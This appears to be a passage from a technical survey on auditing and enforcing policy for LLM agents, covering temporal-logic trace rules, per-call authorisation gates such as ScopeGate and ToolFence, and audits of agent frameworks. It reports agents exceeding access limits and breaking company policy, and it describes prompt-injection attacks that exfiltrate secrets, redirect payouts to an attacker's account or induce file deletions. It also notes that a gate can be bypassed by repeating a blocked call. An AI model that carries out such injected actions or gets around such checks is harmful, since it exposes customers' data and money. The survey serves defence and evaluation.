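In 95% of the 423 successful attacks, the final answer gave no sign of the leak, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed it. A database comparison like τ-bench's would also miss such leaks, because sending a web request doesn't change any customer records. A trace that records tool calls would include each request, and its destination if the trace also records payloads.

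The 88% figure is a poor guide to the risk in a current commercial product, because Lan and colleagues used one small model and deliberately favoured the attacker by placing the secret in plain view and giving the agent almost no safety instructions. Some of the detailed figures are also inconsistent. Among runs that split the data, they report a leak within the first request in 26.3% and within the first three requests in 15.8%, but the second figure can't be lower than the first. The count of 423 is more reliable, because it comes from the server's log and agrees with the separate results for the 16 combinations.

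A further test compared defences over 30 runs each. Every run leaked when there was no defence. Warnings in the prompt and labels around untrusted text reduced this to 57%. A list of permitted web addresses stopped every leak, even though the agent attempted one in all 30 runs. This check was enforced in code, so it worked regardless of what the model requested, as in Quarkslab's test of a medical assistant.

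A benchmark that checks only results can easily miss blocked attempts like these. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents tasks with limits on which systems and accounts they could use, and found 558 runs that broke the limits. A model judge found 331 of these (59%) in the traces after an automatic check of the agents' final work had missed them. In 285 of the missed runs, the agent crossed a boundary without obtaining the data it needed, for example because the system blocked its request. In the other 46, the agent obtained the data through a forbidden action but never submitted it.

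Some violations are hard to see even in a full trace. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested cases in which a company's policy depends on facts that the agent doesn't have. For example, an employee might ask an agent to send a file to a supplier whose contract ended last week, when only the legal department's database records the change. Every step in the trace would look legitimate, and an investigator would have to check that database to find the fault. People reviewed all 600 traces in the study and concluded that each of the five models had broken the policy in at least 54 of 60 risky cases.

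## Formal rules for the order of checks

A language model that judges traces can give different verdicts on the same trace. When a policy requires steps in a certain order, developers can write the requirement as a formula and test traces against it with a program, which always returns the same verdict for the same trace.

### Temporal logic and DECLARE

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for when something is true. Computer scientists have used it to reason about programs since the 1970s. Four operators are enough for most rules about agents:

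| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Always p | p holds at every step from now on |
| Eventually p | p holds now or at some later step |
| p until q | p holds at every step before q happens, and q does happen |
| p weak until q | As above, but q may never happen, in which case p holds to the end |

For security checks, weak until is usually the right choice. Suppose a bank requires "no account read until the identity check". If a customer only asks about opening hours, the identity check never happens, so the run would break the rule under the ordinary "until" but satisfy it under weak until.

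Standard temporal logic assumes that a run continues forever. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses a version for runs that end, which suits agents as well as business processes.

Companies already compare records of their processes with the rules for them. Burattin and Maggi (2015), in *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models*, define conformance checking as verifying whether the behaviour recorded in a log is in line with the expected behaviour. One language for this, DECLARE, provides ready-made templates, each with a temporal formula behind it. De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate three of them with ticket bookings:

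- **Precedence:** a customer can collect a ticket only after paying.
- **Response:** after paying, the customer must eventually collect the ticket.
- **Not coexistence:** a customer can't both collect the ticket and cancel the booking.

DECLARE permits any sequence of steps that doesn't break a constraint. This suits agents, which can complete the same task in many legitimate ways. A flowchart would have to include each of these sequences.

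### Two rules for a bank agent

In the earlier bank example, `get_current_user` returns the signed-in customer's number and `get_transactions` returns the transactions for any number it receives. The bank's first rule could be that no account read may come before a successful identity check. Its second could be that every customer number the agent reads must match one verified earlier. With W for weak until, the rules are:

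```
Rule 1:  (no get_transactions)  W  (get_current_user returns a customer)

Rule 2:  for every customer number x:
         (no get_transactions for x)  W  (get_current_user returns x)
```

Suppose the agent also has a tool called `log_access`, which adds an entry to the bank's access log, and that one run leaves this trace:

```
0  get_current_user()      result: customer 1
1  get_transactions(1)     result: customer 1's transactions
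2  get_transactions(2)     result: customer 2's transactions
3  log_access()            result: entry saved
```

To test Rule 1, the program finds the first successful identity check, at step 0, and confirms that no account read came before it, so the trace satisfies the rule. To test Rule 2, the program collects the customer numbers in the trace and tests a copy of the rule for each. The copy for customer 1 holds because step 0 returned 1 before step 1 read that account. Step 2 breaks the copy for customer 2 because no step returned that number.

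*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of formula for an agent that books business trips and must check the distance first. It tracks each route separately, so a check of Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The paper also reports that the scoring program of one benchmark, SOP-Bench, accepts some incorrect traces because it ignores the arguments of tool calls. A bank that tested only Rule 1 would accept incorrect traces for the same reason.

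Any trace that satisfies Rule 2 also satisfies Rule 1, but Rule 1 is still useful for debugging because it distinguishes a missing identity check from a check on the wrong customer. It also needs less data, because a program can test the order of the two calls without payloads.

Rule 2 is simple because the bank verifies the same number that the agent then uses. The online shop's case is harder because its trace doesn't show who owns order 4418 until the agent has read the order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by letting rules query the database. In its example, an agent may read an order only if an earlier customer lookup succeeded and the database lists that customer as the order's owner.

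### The compliance score in AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a rule language based on temporal logic, together with a score for how well a trace complies. They record each step as four items:

```
(tool name, arguments, result, position in the trace)
```

These are enough to test both bank rules. But the record has no start or end times, so it can't show that input screening started before a tool call and finished after it. To detect that fault, a developer would have to record the screening verdict as a separate event when it arrived.

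AgentLTL also has a shortcut for order, `Before(A, B)`, but it has problems as a security check that the weak-until formula avoids. `Before` compares only the first call to each tool and ignores their results, so a failed identity check would count. It is also false if either call is absent, so it would flag the customer who asked only about opening hours.

For their experiments, Elkoussy and Perez generated the rules for each task from a correct reference trace. They grouped the rules into six layers:

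| Layer | What the rules check | Weight of each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | The agent took the required branch and not the forbidden one | 2 |
| 2. Prompt arguments | Arguments match values given in the prompt | 1.5 |
| 3. Global order | All required calls appear in the right sequence | 4 |
| 4. Pairwise order | One particular call comes before another | 3 |
| 5. Call counts | The agent called each tool the right number of times | 3 |
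| 6. Exact arguments | All arguments are right, including values computed from earlier results | 1 |

The compliance score is the share of the total weight that belongs to satisfied rules:

```
compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)
```

Suppose the bank adds Rule 3, that every account read must eventually be followed by an entry in the access log. Step 3 of the trace satisfies it. If the three rules have weights of 3, 2 and 1, only Rule 2 is broken, and the score is:

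```
1 − 2 / (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.67
```

The agent has read a stranger's transactions, yet its score of 0.67 may look like a partial success. The score also depends on how many other rules there are. If the bank adds 20 minor rules with a weight of 1 each and the agent follows them all, the same leak gives a score of 1 − 2/26, or 0.92. Because a rule is either broken or not, reading 500 strangers' accounts lowers the score no more than reading one.

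AgentLTL's own weights would make this worse for the bank, because a wrong customer number is an argument error and the argument layers have the lowest weights. Elkoussy and Perez gave exact arguments a low weight so that one early arithmetic mistake, which makes later values wrong too, wouldn't ruin the whole score. That makes sense for arithmetic, but in authorisation the argument is often the only thing wrong.

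AgentPex's gated minimum addresses the same problem by capping the total at the lowest critical score. More simply, the bank could fail any run that breaks Rule 1 or Rule 2 and average only the scores for the remaining rules.

### Checking after the run or before each call

A program can check rules while the agent is still working or on the finished trace. After the run, the program has every step and can determine whether the agent followed each rule. This is useful for debugging and comparing models, but it is too late to prevent a leak.

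To prevent a breach, the program has to check each call before the call runs. It adds the proposed call to the steps so far and tests this partial trace, known as a prefix. In the bank's trace, the program would test steps 0 and 1 together with the proposed `get_transactions(2)`. This call would breach Rule 2, and nothing the agent did later could repair that, so the program can safely block it.

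Rule 3 is different. After step 1 the log entry is missing, but the agent may still write it. De Giacomo and colleagues use four verdicts to handle such cases. A rule can be satisfied or violated at a given moment, and either verdict can be temporary or permanent. For the bank's trace, the verdicts are:

| After step | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Identity check | Permanently satisfied | Temporarily satisfied | Temporarily satisfied |
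| 1. Read customer 1 | Permanently satisfied | Temporarily satisfied | Temporarily violated |
| 2. Read customer 2 | Permanently satisfied | Permanently violated | Temporarily violated |
| 3. Log entry | Permanently satisfied | Permanently violated | Temporarily satisfied |

A program that blocked calls on a temporary violation would block every account read, because the log entry that Rule 3 requires comes after the read. AgentLTL therefore blocks only on permanent violations and waits until the end of the run to decide whether rules like Rule 3 were broken. If the bank wants an earlier answer, it can set a deadline, such as a log entry within three steps of each read. The program can then decide as soon as the deadline passes.

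In MENTOR, agents finish a task by calling `done`. The system rejects that call if a required step is outstanding and suggests what to do next. This makes the agent more likely to complete the step but can't guarantee it, because the agent can run out of allowed calls first.

Checking rules one at a time can also miss a conflict between them. In the ticket example, suppose a customer pays and then cancels. The response rule now requires the customer to collect a ticket, and the not-coexistence rule forbids it. Neither rule is permanently violated on its own, but no continuation can satisfy both. De Giacomo and colleagues also monitor all the rules together, which detects the conflict as soon as the customer cancels. AgentLTL's published algorithm tests each rule separately, so it would allow the cancellation.

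### How models performed under the rules

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 task templates, which involved procedures such as loops, branches and processing every item in a list. The tasks had five levels of difficulty and required between 2 and 50 tool calls. Each model had 360 runs in each of three settings:

- **Baseline:** the program scores the finished trace and doesn't intervene.
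- **Block-and-warn:** the program blocks a call that breaks a rule and sends the model a warning.
- **Forced termination:** the program also blocks such calls, but ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Elkoussy and Perez call this "soft-block".

The table gives the average compliance score in each setting, and the share of correct final answers in the first two.

| Model | Compliance: baseline | Compliance: block-and-warn | Compliance: forced termination | Correct: baseline | Correct: block-and-warn |
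|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% | 77% |

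In the baseline setting, every model did worst on the global order layer, with pass rates from 11% to 69%. Models often failed these checks even when their answers were correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on global order.

Elkoussy and Perez think many order violations come from shortcuts, such as sending calls together when they should run one after another. In the bank's case, a model that requested the identity check and the account read in one batch would have chosen the customer number before the check had confirmed who the customer was.

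Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Forced termination did worse, which Elkoussy and Perez attribute to runs ending before the model could recover from its mistakes. They write that forced termination was the worst setting for four models, but their figures show this for only three: Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6.

Better compliance didn't always mean better answers. Block-and-warn raised the share of correct answers by about two percentage points on average, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. The other five models got worse, DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 23 points. Elkoussy and Perez say they can't yet explain when enforcement helps and when it hurts, so developers need to measure both effects on their own tasks.

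Block-and-warn is also unsuitable as an authorisation gate because if the model immediately repeats a blocked call, the program treats the repeat as a deliberate override and runs it. An agent could therefore get customer 2's transactions by making the same call twice. Models rarely repeated a blocked call, but they did so after about 4% of the 61,111 blocks for wrong prompt arguments.

The tools in this experiment were simple arithmetic functions with names like `tool_a`, so a correct answer depended on following the procedure. None of them verified a user or returned private data. The results are good evidence that models often fail to follow a prescribed order, even when they reach the right answer. But the results can't show how often a customer-service agent would skip an identity check, where a mistake has more obvious consequences than doing arithmetic steps out of order.

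The score can also serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 simplified tasks. On 39 tasks with patterns that weren't in the training data, its compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and its share of correct answers from 8% to 46%. The rules may not account for all of this improvement, because half of the reward was for correct answers and similarity to the reference trace rather than compliance.

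### FORGE and rules over a graph

Other systems use different kinds of rules. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as asking the user to confirm any payment above a set amount. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which checks each call before it runs, as AgentLTL can. FORGE differs mainly in testing its rules on a graph instead of a list.

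The graph links each event to the earlier messages and results that may have influenced it. This helps when several agents work at once. A list of events might put one subagent's identity check before another's account read, even if the second subagent never received the result. The graph has no path from that check to the read, so a rule that requires one would block the read.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on a system of five agents that answers questions about drug safety. An agent needed approval in its current session before it could query a US government database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none. They answered all the questions correctly with or without FORGE.

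A link in the graph shows only possible influence, because FORGE treats each model response as dependent on everything in the conversation the model received, whether or not the model used it. This is cautious for a rule that blocks leaks, since extra links can only lead to more blocking. It is less cautious for a rule that requires approval, because an approval somewhere in the conversation may have had nothing to do with the call.

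FORGE's rules for τ²-bench's retail tasks include close equivalents of the two bank rules. In plain words:

```
Deny a tool call if no user is authenticated
    (except for login, calculation and transfer to a person).
Deny a tool call if its user ID differs from the authenticated user's ID.
```

The second rule applies only to calls that contain a user ID, so by itself it wouldn't stop an agent from fetching a neighbour's order by order number. The rule by Kamath and colleagues would, because it looks up the order's owner.

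Enforcing the full set of rules raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Palumbo and colleagues also examined 1,368 retail runs without enforcement. In 17 of them, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those runs still got full marks. The lookups returned only catalogue information, so these procedural violations leaked no personal data.

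FORGE guarantees that a call its rules deny will never run, as long as every relevant call passes through FORGE and the facts it receives about users, calls and results are accurate. The rules have no effect on a network connection that an agent's code opens outside the channels FORGE monitors.

### Mistakes in rules and gaps in traces

A check can work perfectly and still give the wrong result if its rule is written incorrectly. De Giacomo and colleagues, who specialize in this logic, give an example formula for "no ticket before payment" that, as printed, also accepts runs in which a customer collects a ticket and never pays. The last part of the formula exempts runs in which nobody pays, when it should exempt runs in which nobody collects a ticket.

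A rule can also be valid logic but fail to match the policy. The example rule by Kamath and colleagues accepts only the e-mail lookup. Used alone, it would reject customers who identify themselves by name and postcode, which τ-bench's retail policy allows. FORGE's airline policy is too permissive. It requires the customer's confirmation before a booking, but the confirmation can come from anywhere in the conversation and needn't concern that booking, so a "yes" to one flight could permit the purchase of another.

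Kamath and colleagues report that their system raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance from 77.4% to 100%. This shows that the enforcement works, but not that the rules capture everything the company wanted.

Language models can help write the rules. In MENTOR, one model translates a company manual into formulas while another writes test traces and labels them as compliant or not. A program finds the disagreements, and the models revise their work until the formulas and labels match. Anand and colleagues note that a match is evidence of a correct translation but not proof, because both models could misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Weaker models produced worse rules, so the researchers used Claude Opus 5 for this step.

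Developers can catch some mistakes by testing each rule on a few short traces by hand. For Rule 2, these should include a correct run, a run with no identity check, a run with a failed check, a run that reads the wrong account and a run that reads no account.

The trace must also be complete. If the tracing system loses the `get_current_user` step from a correct run, the program will report a violation, and an investigator will probably find the gap. If it loses `get_transactions(2)` from the faulty run, the trace will satisfy both rules and nobody will have a reason to investigate. The same thing happens if the agent reads the account through a tool that the rules don't mention. A reported violation is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, unless the bank has compared the trace with the database's log.

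## Code audits and enforcement tests

A complete trace can show that `get_transactions` ran for customer 2 without showing whether any code checked that the call was allowed. To find out, an investigator can read the software that runs the agent's tools (a code audit), or send it a forbidden call and see whether the call runs (an enforcement test).

### The confused deputy

The bank's `get_transactions` tool can read every account because it has to serve every customer. Customer 1 can't read other people's accounts herself, but she may be able to make the agent do it for her. Security researchers call an agent that does this a confused deputy, meaning a program that misuses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988.

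Someone other than the user can misuse an agent. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, considers attackers who control only text that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. A model with a hidden backdoor could request the same harmful call as a model that has read an injected instruction. A check on the call itself can stop it in either case, because the check doesn't depend on why the model made the request.

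Capability gating usually can't stop a confused deputy, as with the request for the neighbour's order, and neither can a check on the form of the arguments. If the shop's agent requests a $250 refund to a stranger's account, the request passes that check because the amount is a number and the account number is well formed. Per-call authorisation can refuse the refund by comparing the account with the one the customer paid from.

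### The June 2026 audit

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit covered fixed versions of the public source code, so others can read the same code. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a deterministic check of the actual argument values that runs after the model requests a call and before the tool acts, and that refuses the call if the check itself fails.

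All three limit which tools an agent can use, but none had such a check by default.

| Software | Audited version | Default limits | Values that no default check authorises |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Commits 00ad96c and bdb323e | Registered tools; usually the form of the input | All tool arguments |
| LlamaIndex | 0.14.23 (commit 520aa4e) | Registered tools | All tool arguments |
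| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | Permitted actions; scope of the Stripe key | Amount, customer, payment and similar arguments |

LangChain, for example, looks up the tool by the name the model supplied, usually checks the form of the input, and then runs the tool. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an error to the model but raises no security alert, so developers have to search the traces to find such attempts.

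The audit is good evidence of what developers get if they add no checks. It doesn't show how many working agents lack a check, since developers can write their own. Stripe's remote server, which the audit did not cover, could also refuse a payment that the toolkit forwards.

#### Callbacks

A callback is a function that the framework runs when something happens, such as the start of a tool call. The audit describes LangChain's callbacks as "observability, not a mandatory veto", because the callback that runs just before a tool can't block the call through its return value.

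By contrast, *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists LangChain's `on_tool_start` callback as a blocking enforcement point. A setting may explain the disagreement. According to LangChain's *raise_error* documentation, an option controls whether an exception inside a callback causes an error in the program, and it is off by default. A callback that tries to refuse a call by raising an exception will therefore probably not stop the tool unless the developer has turned the option on. An investigator who finds a callback's refusal in a trace still needs to check whether the tool ran.

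#### Defaults since the audit

LangChain lets a person review an agent's tool calls, but only if the developer installs a component for this and lists the tools it covers. According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the component presents all the calls from one model response together by default, and version 1.4.6 or later can pause for each call separately. LangChain plans to make separate pauses the default in its next major release, but this wouldn't add review to agents without the component.

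Code can do the same job without a person. LangChain provides a wrapper that receives both the requested call and the function that executes it. The developer's code can compare the call's arguments with the login session and, if they don't match, return an error without executing the call.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) still describes three frameworks as lacking a default check on argument values, but it cites an audit for this, so it is weak evidence about newer releases. LlamaIndex and the Stripe toolkit could have changed since the versions in the table. A developer can check whether their own version blocks a forbidden call by sending one to a test system.

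Some products do authorise each tool call. AWS's AgentCore, for example, has a gateway that checks every tool request against the company's policies before the tool runs, and blocks requests by default.

### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools and allows or refuses each call. An operator writes its policy and keeps it where the model can't change it. Suppose the policy lets an agent pay up to $500 to one verified account, and an injected instruction makes the model request a payout to an attacker:

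```
send_payout(account: acct_ATTACKER_999, amount: 250)

1. Scope           send_payout is in the policy            continue
2. Authorisation   account is not on the verified list     DENY
3. Money ceiling   not reached
4. Idempotency     not reached
5. Default deny    not reached
```

With the verified account `acct_MERCHANT_001`, the call would pass the authorisation stage. The money stage would then confirm that 250 is a finite number between zero and the ceiling. The idempotency stage requires trusted code to supply a key, which the payment system uses to recognise a repeated request. ScopeGate allows the call only if it passes all these stages, and treats any error as a refusal.

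The published algorithm checks an argument only if the policy lists permitted values for it, so if the operator forgets to restrict `account`, every account passes. It also checks only that an idempotency key is present, so the payment system still has to reject duplicates.

Mellafe Zuvic's main test used a request, fixed in advance, to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's ordinary code ran the request against a mock payment system and the account changed, while ScopeGate refused it. The test is strong evidence of how the software handles this request, but because no model generated it, the test doesn't show how often models make such requests.

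ScopeGate also passed several broader tests:

- It refused all 48 prepared attacks, which included account names with lookalike characters and invalid amounts.
- An AI attacker that saw the reason for each refusal made 29 forbidden requests over 40 rounds, and ScopeGate refused them all.
- Three models acting as payment agents each attempted a forbidden payout in all ten trials, and none succeeded.
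- ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate requests in a control test.

The prepared attacks exposed a bug in an earlier prototype. The prototype rejected amounts above the ceiling, but it accepted the special value NaN ("not a number") because NaN isn't greater than any number. Mellafe Zuvic fixed this by requiring the amount to be a valid number within the range.

These are small tests by the person who designed the control, and no real money moved. The ten legitimate requests are particularly weak evidence that ScopeGate won't block normal work. If it wrongly refused one request in five, it would still have about an 11% chance of allowing all ten.

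### Instructions in the prompt and checks outside the model

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) compares the two places where a developer can put a permission for agents that delete files. The permission is a signed token that covers one folder and expires. In the prompt version, the permission is advisory because the prompt states the token requirement, but the model can still request a deletion without a token. In the external version, the software that runs the deletion tool verifies the token.

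With the advisory version, four models attempted a deletion in 62–100% of trials when a validly signed record contained a hostile instruction. Leong tested the external version on a real directory of files with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table separates attempted calls from those that deleted something.

| Situation | Trials | Attempted deletions | Trials with a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
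| Hostile instruction, no token | 150 | 123 | 0 |
| Token, target outside its folder | 36 | 31 | 0 |
| Token, path that climbs out of its folder | 36 | 21 | 0 |
| Token, link that leads out of its folder | 36 | 34 | 0 |
| Token, hostile instruction targets its folder | 42 | 41 | 31 |
| Token, deletion approved by the owner | 150 | Not reported | 120 |

The software refused all 209 attempts in the first four rows. In the fifth row, the hostile instruction was to do something the token permitted, and the agent deleted files in 31 of 42 trials. The check worked as designed, but it couldn't distinguish a deletion the owner wanted from one an attacker had induced. The agent was still a confused deputy, though the token limited the damage to one folder.

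In each of the 34 link attempts, the path appeared to lie inside the permitted folder but led to files outside it. The successful check followed the link before deciding. A check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. A trace that contained only the requested path would look harmless whichever check was used.

The zeros are evidence that the checks worked on these cases, but they don't measure how well the checks would resist a determined attacker. Leong compared the files before and after each of the 600 trials that reached a model, and the changes always matched the software's record of allowed deletions. That makes the execution counts fairly reliable. But Leong has not released the code or data, and nobody else has replicated the results. The sandbox figures come from an October revision of a paper first released in August. The revision withdrew several earlier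 claims, including that models recognised a forged instruction and then followed it.

Microsoft's *Securing MCP* found a lower violation rate than the other study when it relied on safety instructions in the prompt: 26.67% of adversarial scenarios, apparently 12 of 45. The two studies used different tasks and attacks, so the difference between their rates is weak evidence of which instructions work better.

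### The right tool with the wrong recipient

A fixed list of accounts suits a merchant with one payout account, but not a personal assistant whose user asks it to pay whoever sent the latest bill. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) presents a system that works out the permitted values for each task.

Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, the permission could be:

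```
Tool:       send_money
Amount:     100, from the user's request
Recipient:  the name in the specified bill
Uses:       1
```

Suppose the bill names BillPay, and an injected message elsewhere tells the agent to pay Mallory. Both payments use the right tool and amount. A deterministic program allows the payment to BillPay and refuses the one to Mallory, because that name didn't come from the bill. It also refuses a second payment once the agent has paid BillPay. If the task turns out to need a tool that the original permissions omitted, another model can review the request and add the tool.

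On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Most of the attacks tried to make the agent use an unrelated tool, but 85 of the 609 task-attack pairs kept the expected tool and changed an argument.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested more directly how much the arguments matter, using Llama 3.3 70B on another benchmark. With the full ToolFence, 5.1% of attacks succeeded. When they removed its checks on sensitive arguments, 24.0% succeeded, while the agent completed almost the same share of tasks under attack.

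ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent on 200 AgentDojo cases (10.3 seconds compared with 6.3 seconds). CaMeL, an earlier defence that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the work, took 12.95 times as long.

ToolFence did much worse against attacks that spread their instructions across many records. With Qwen3-max, these attacks succeeded in 29.4% of cases, down from 76.3% without a defence. Such an attack can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may then grant too broad a permission. In another test, ToolFence's strictest setting wrongly allowed five calls, all from a task where the user's request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Because the account number came from the user, checking its origin couldn't expose the fraud.

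ToolFence and ScopeGate differ on whether a model may help write the policy. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from model output, since an attacker who influences the model could then influence the policy. ToolFence accepts some of this risk in exchange for flexibility, and limits it by hiding outside text from the model that writes the original permissions. This flexibility also makes investigations harder, because every task can have a different policy.

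### Approvals that don't control the action

Software can also prompt a person for approval and then proceed regardless of the answer. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested public workflows for n8n, a task-automation program. They ran each workflow twice with the same content, once choosing Approve and once Reject, and intercepted calls to outside services so that the tests had no real effects.

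In four of 59 comparable workflows, the protected action ran even after the reviewer rejected it. Three of these sent a message, queued a video or published a post without checking the reviewer's answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch marked the item as approved. All four contained an approval step, so an audit that looked only for such a step would have passed them. Deng and colleagues selected workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so the 7% rate may not apply to n8n workflows in general.

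An approval can also go out of date. In tests of the agent framework Agno, a reviewer approved a bank transfer on condition that the account kept a certain reserve. Another payment reduced the balance before the transfer ran, but the transfer still went ahead in all four such runs with each of three models. Anyone who saw only the approval and the transfer in a trace would think the order was correct.

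CrewAI, another framework, showed the opposite fault. It recorded approvals but failed to run the approved action in 336 of 672 test runs. The fact that an action didn't run is therefore weak evidence that somebody refused it.

### What an authorisation record needs

Suppose two different histories would leave exactly the same records, and the agent broke the policy in only one of them. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an investigator who has only those records can't reliably say whether the agent broke the policy, so the right verdict is "undecidable".

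This gives a way to work out which fields a trace needs. For the $250 payout, a sufficient record might be:

```
Requested:  send_payout(acct_MERCHANT_001, 250)
Identity:   merchant 1, from the login session
Policy:     payout rules, version 12
Decision:   allow; verified account, amount within the limit
Executed:   send_payout(acct_MERCHANT_001, 250)
Effect:     one payment of $250 to acct_MERCHANT_001
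```

Each row of the next table removes one kind of information and gives two explanations that fit the rest. For the policy row, suppose the company had lowered the limit from $500 to $200 that morning.

| Missing information | One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Requested arguments | The model requested the merchant's account | The model requested an attacker's account, and a reviewer corrected it |
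| Trusted identity | Merchant 1 was signed in | Someone else was signed in and typed merchant 1's number |
| Policy version | The check used the old $500 limit | The check used the new $200 limit but compared the amount incorrectly |
| Decision and reason | A check ran and allowed the payout | No check ran |
| Executed arguments and effect | The merchant received one payment | Later code changed the account or paid twice |

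The explanations call for different repairs. For example, an outdated limit means the company needs to fix how it distributes policies, while a wrong comparison is a bug in the check. Mainstream trace formats have fields for arguments and results, but developers usually have to add the identity, policy version and decision themselves.

A trace needs separate fields for requested and executed arguments because code or people can change a call before it runs. In LangChain, reviewers can edit a call's arguments, and a wrapper can execute a call several times with different arguments. The trace also needs a separate entry for the call's effect. In Leong's link cases, the requested path would have stayed the same even if the tool had deleted files elsewhere.

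When several agents work together, the name of the last one doesn't show whose authority it used. The architecture in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore records the full chain of delegation and the policy clauses behind each decision. If a merchant's assistant passes a payout to a payment agent, the record would identify the merchant and both agents.

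The code that makes a decision should also supply the reason for it. ScopeGate, for example, gives different reasons for a forbidden account and an error inside ScopeGate, which need different responses. A model's written rationale can't substitute for that reason. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) treat the model's explanation as a set of claims that the server checks against its own facts. A false claim can block a call, but a true one can't permit a call that the ordinary rules forbid. Their record stores short reason codes and hashes instead of the customer's messages, which reduces the privacy risk.

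An investigator should also be careful about which earlier steps to count as support for a later one. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) counts only calls that the system allowed and successfully executed.

How much a record proves also depends on who wrote it. In a constructed example from Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. In the agent's log, one such email is marked as confirmed by the user in the chat. But the firm's policy requires an approval from a separate authorisation server, and that server's log contains none for this email. If the server's log is complete, the email disproves the firm's claim. But if the firm has lost the log for that hour, the missing approval doesn't show whether a person approved the email.

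A tamper-evident log can still lack events that were never recorded. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of 28 planted omissions and false entries. A log kept outside that software revealed all of them. To confirm its claim, the firm would therefore need to get a complete log from its mail gateway and match every relevant email to an approval.

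## Locating the step at fault

When an agent's run ends badly, the call that did the damage is often easy to find, but the mistake behind it may have happened several steps earlier. Suppose the online shop has two customers called Ana Silva. Customer 12 asks for a refund on a late order, and the agent looks her up by name alone:

```
1  find_customer("Ana Silva")   result: customer 57
2  list_orders(57)              result: order 4420
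3  get_order(4420)              result: delivered nine days late
4  issue_refund(4420)           result: refund paid to customer 57
```

The refund at step 4 goes to the wrong person, but the run went wrong at step 1. Steps 2 to 4 would all have been correct if customer 57 had made the request.

Failure attribution is the task of finding the step at fault. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) calls this the decisive error step and defines it as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would make the run succeed. Here, a lookup by e-mail address and postcode at step 1 would probably have made the run succeed, but the trace can't confirm this because the corrected run never happened. A benchmark's scores therefore depend on how its developers decided which step was at fault.

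### How researchers decide which step was at fault

People often label the step at fault by reading the finished run. Their labels can agree fairly well. For the failed coding runs in *TrajAudit* (2026), Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But agreement doesn't show that the labeled step caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who only reads the transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something else that happened in the same run.

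A run can also contain several errors. If the agent confuses two customers and also miscalculates the refund, correcting only one of these errors may not fix the run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes earlier claims that models are bad at locating the step at fault largely to restrictive benchmarks, since a failure can have several reasonable explanations.

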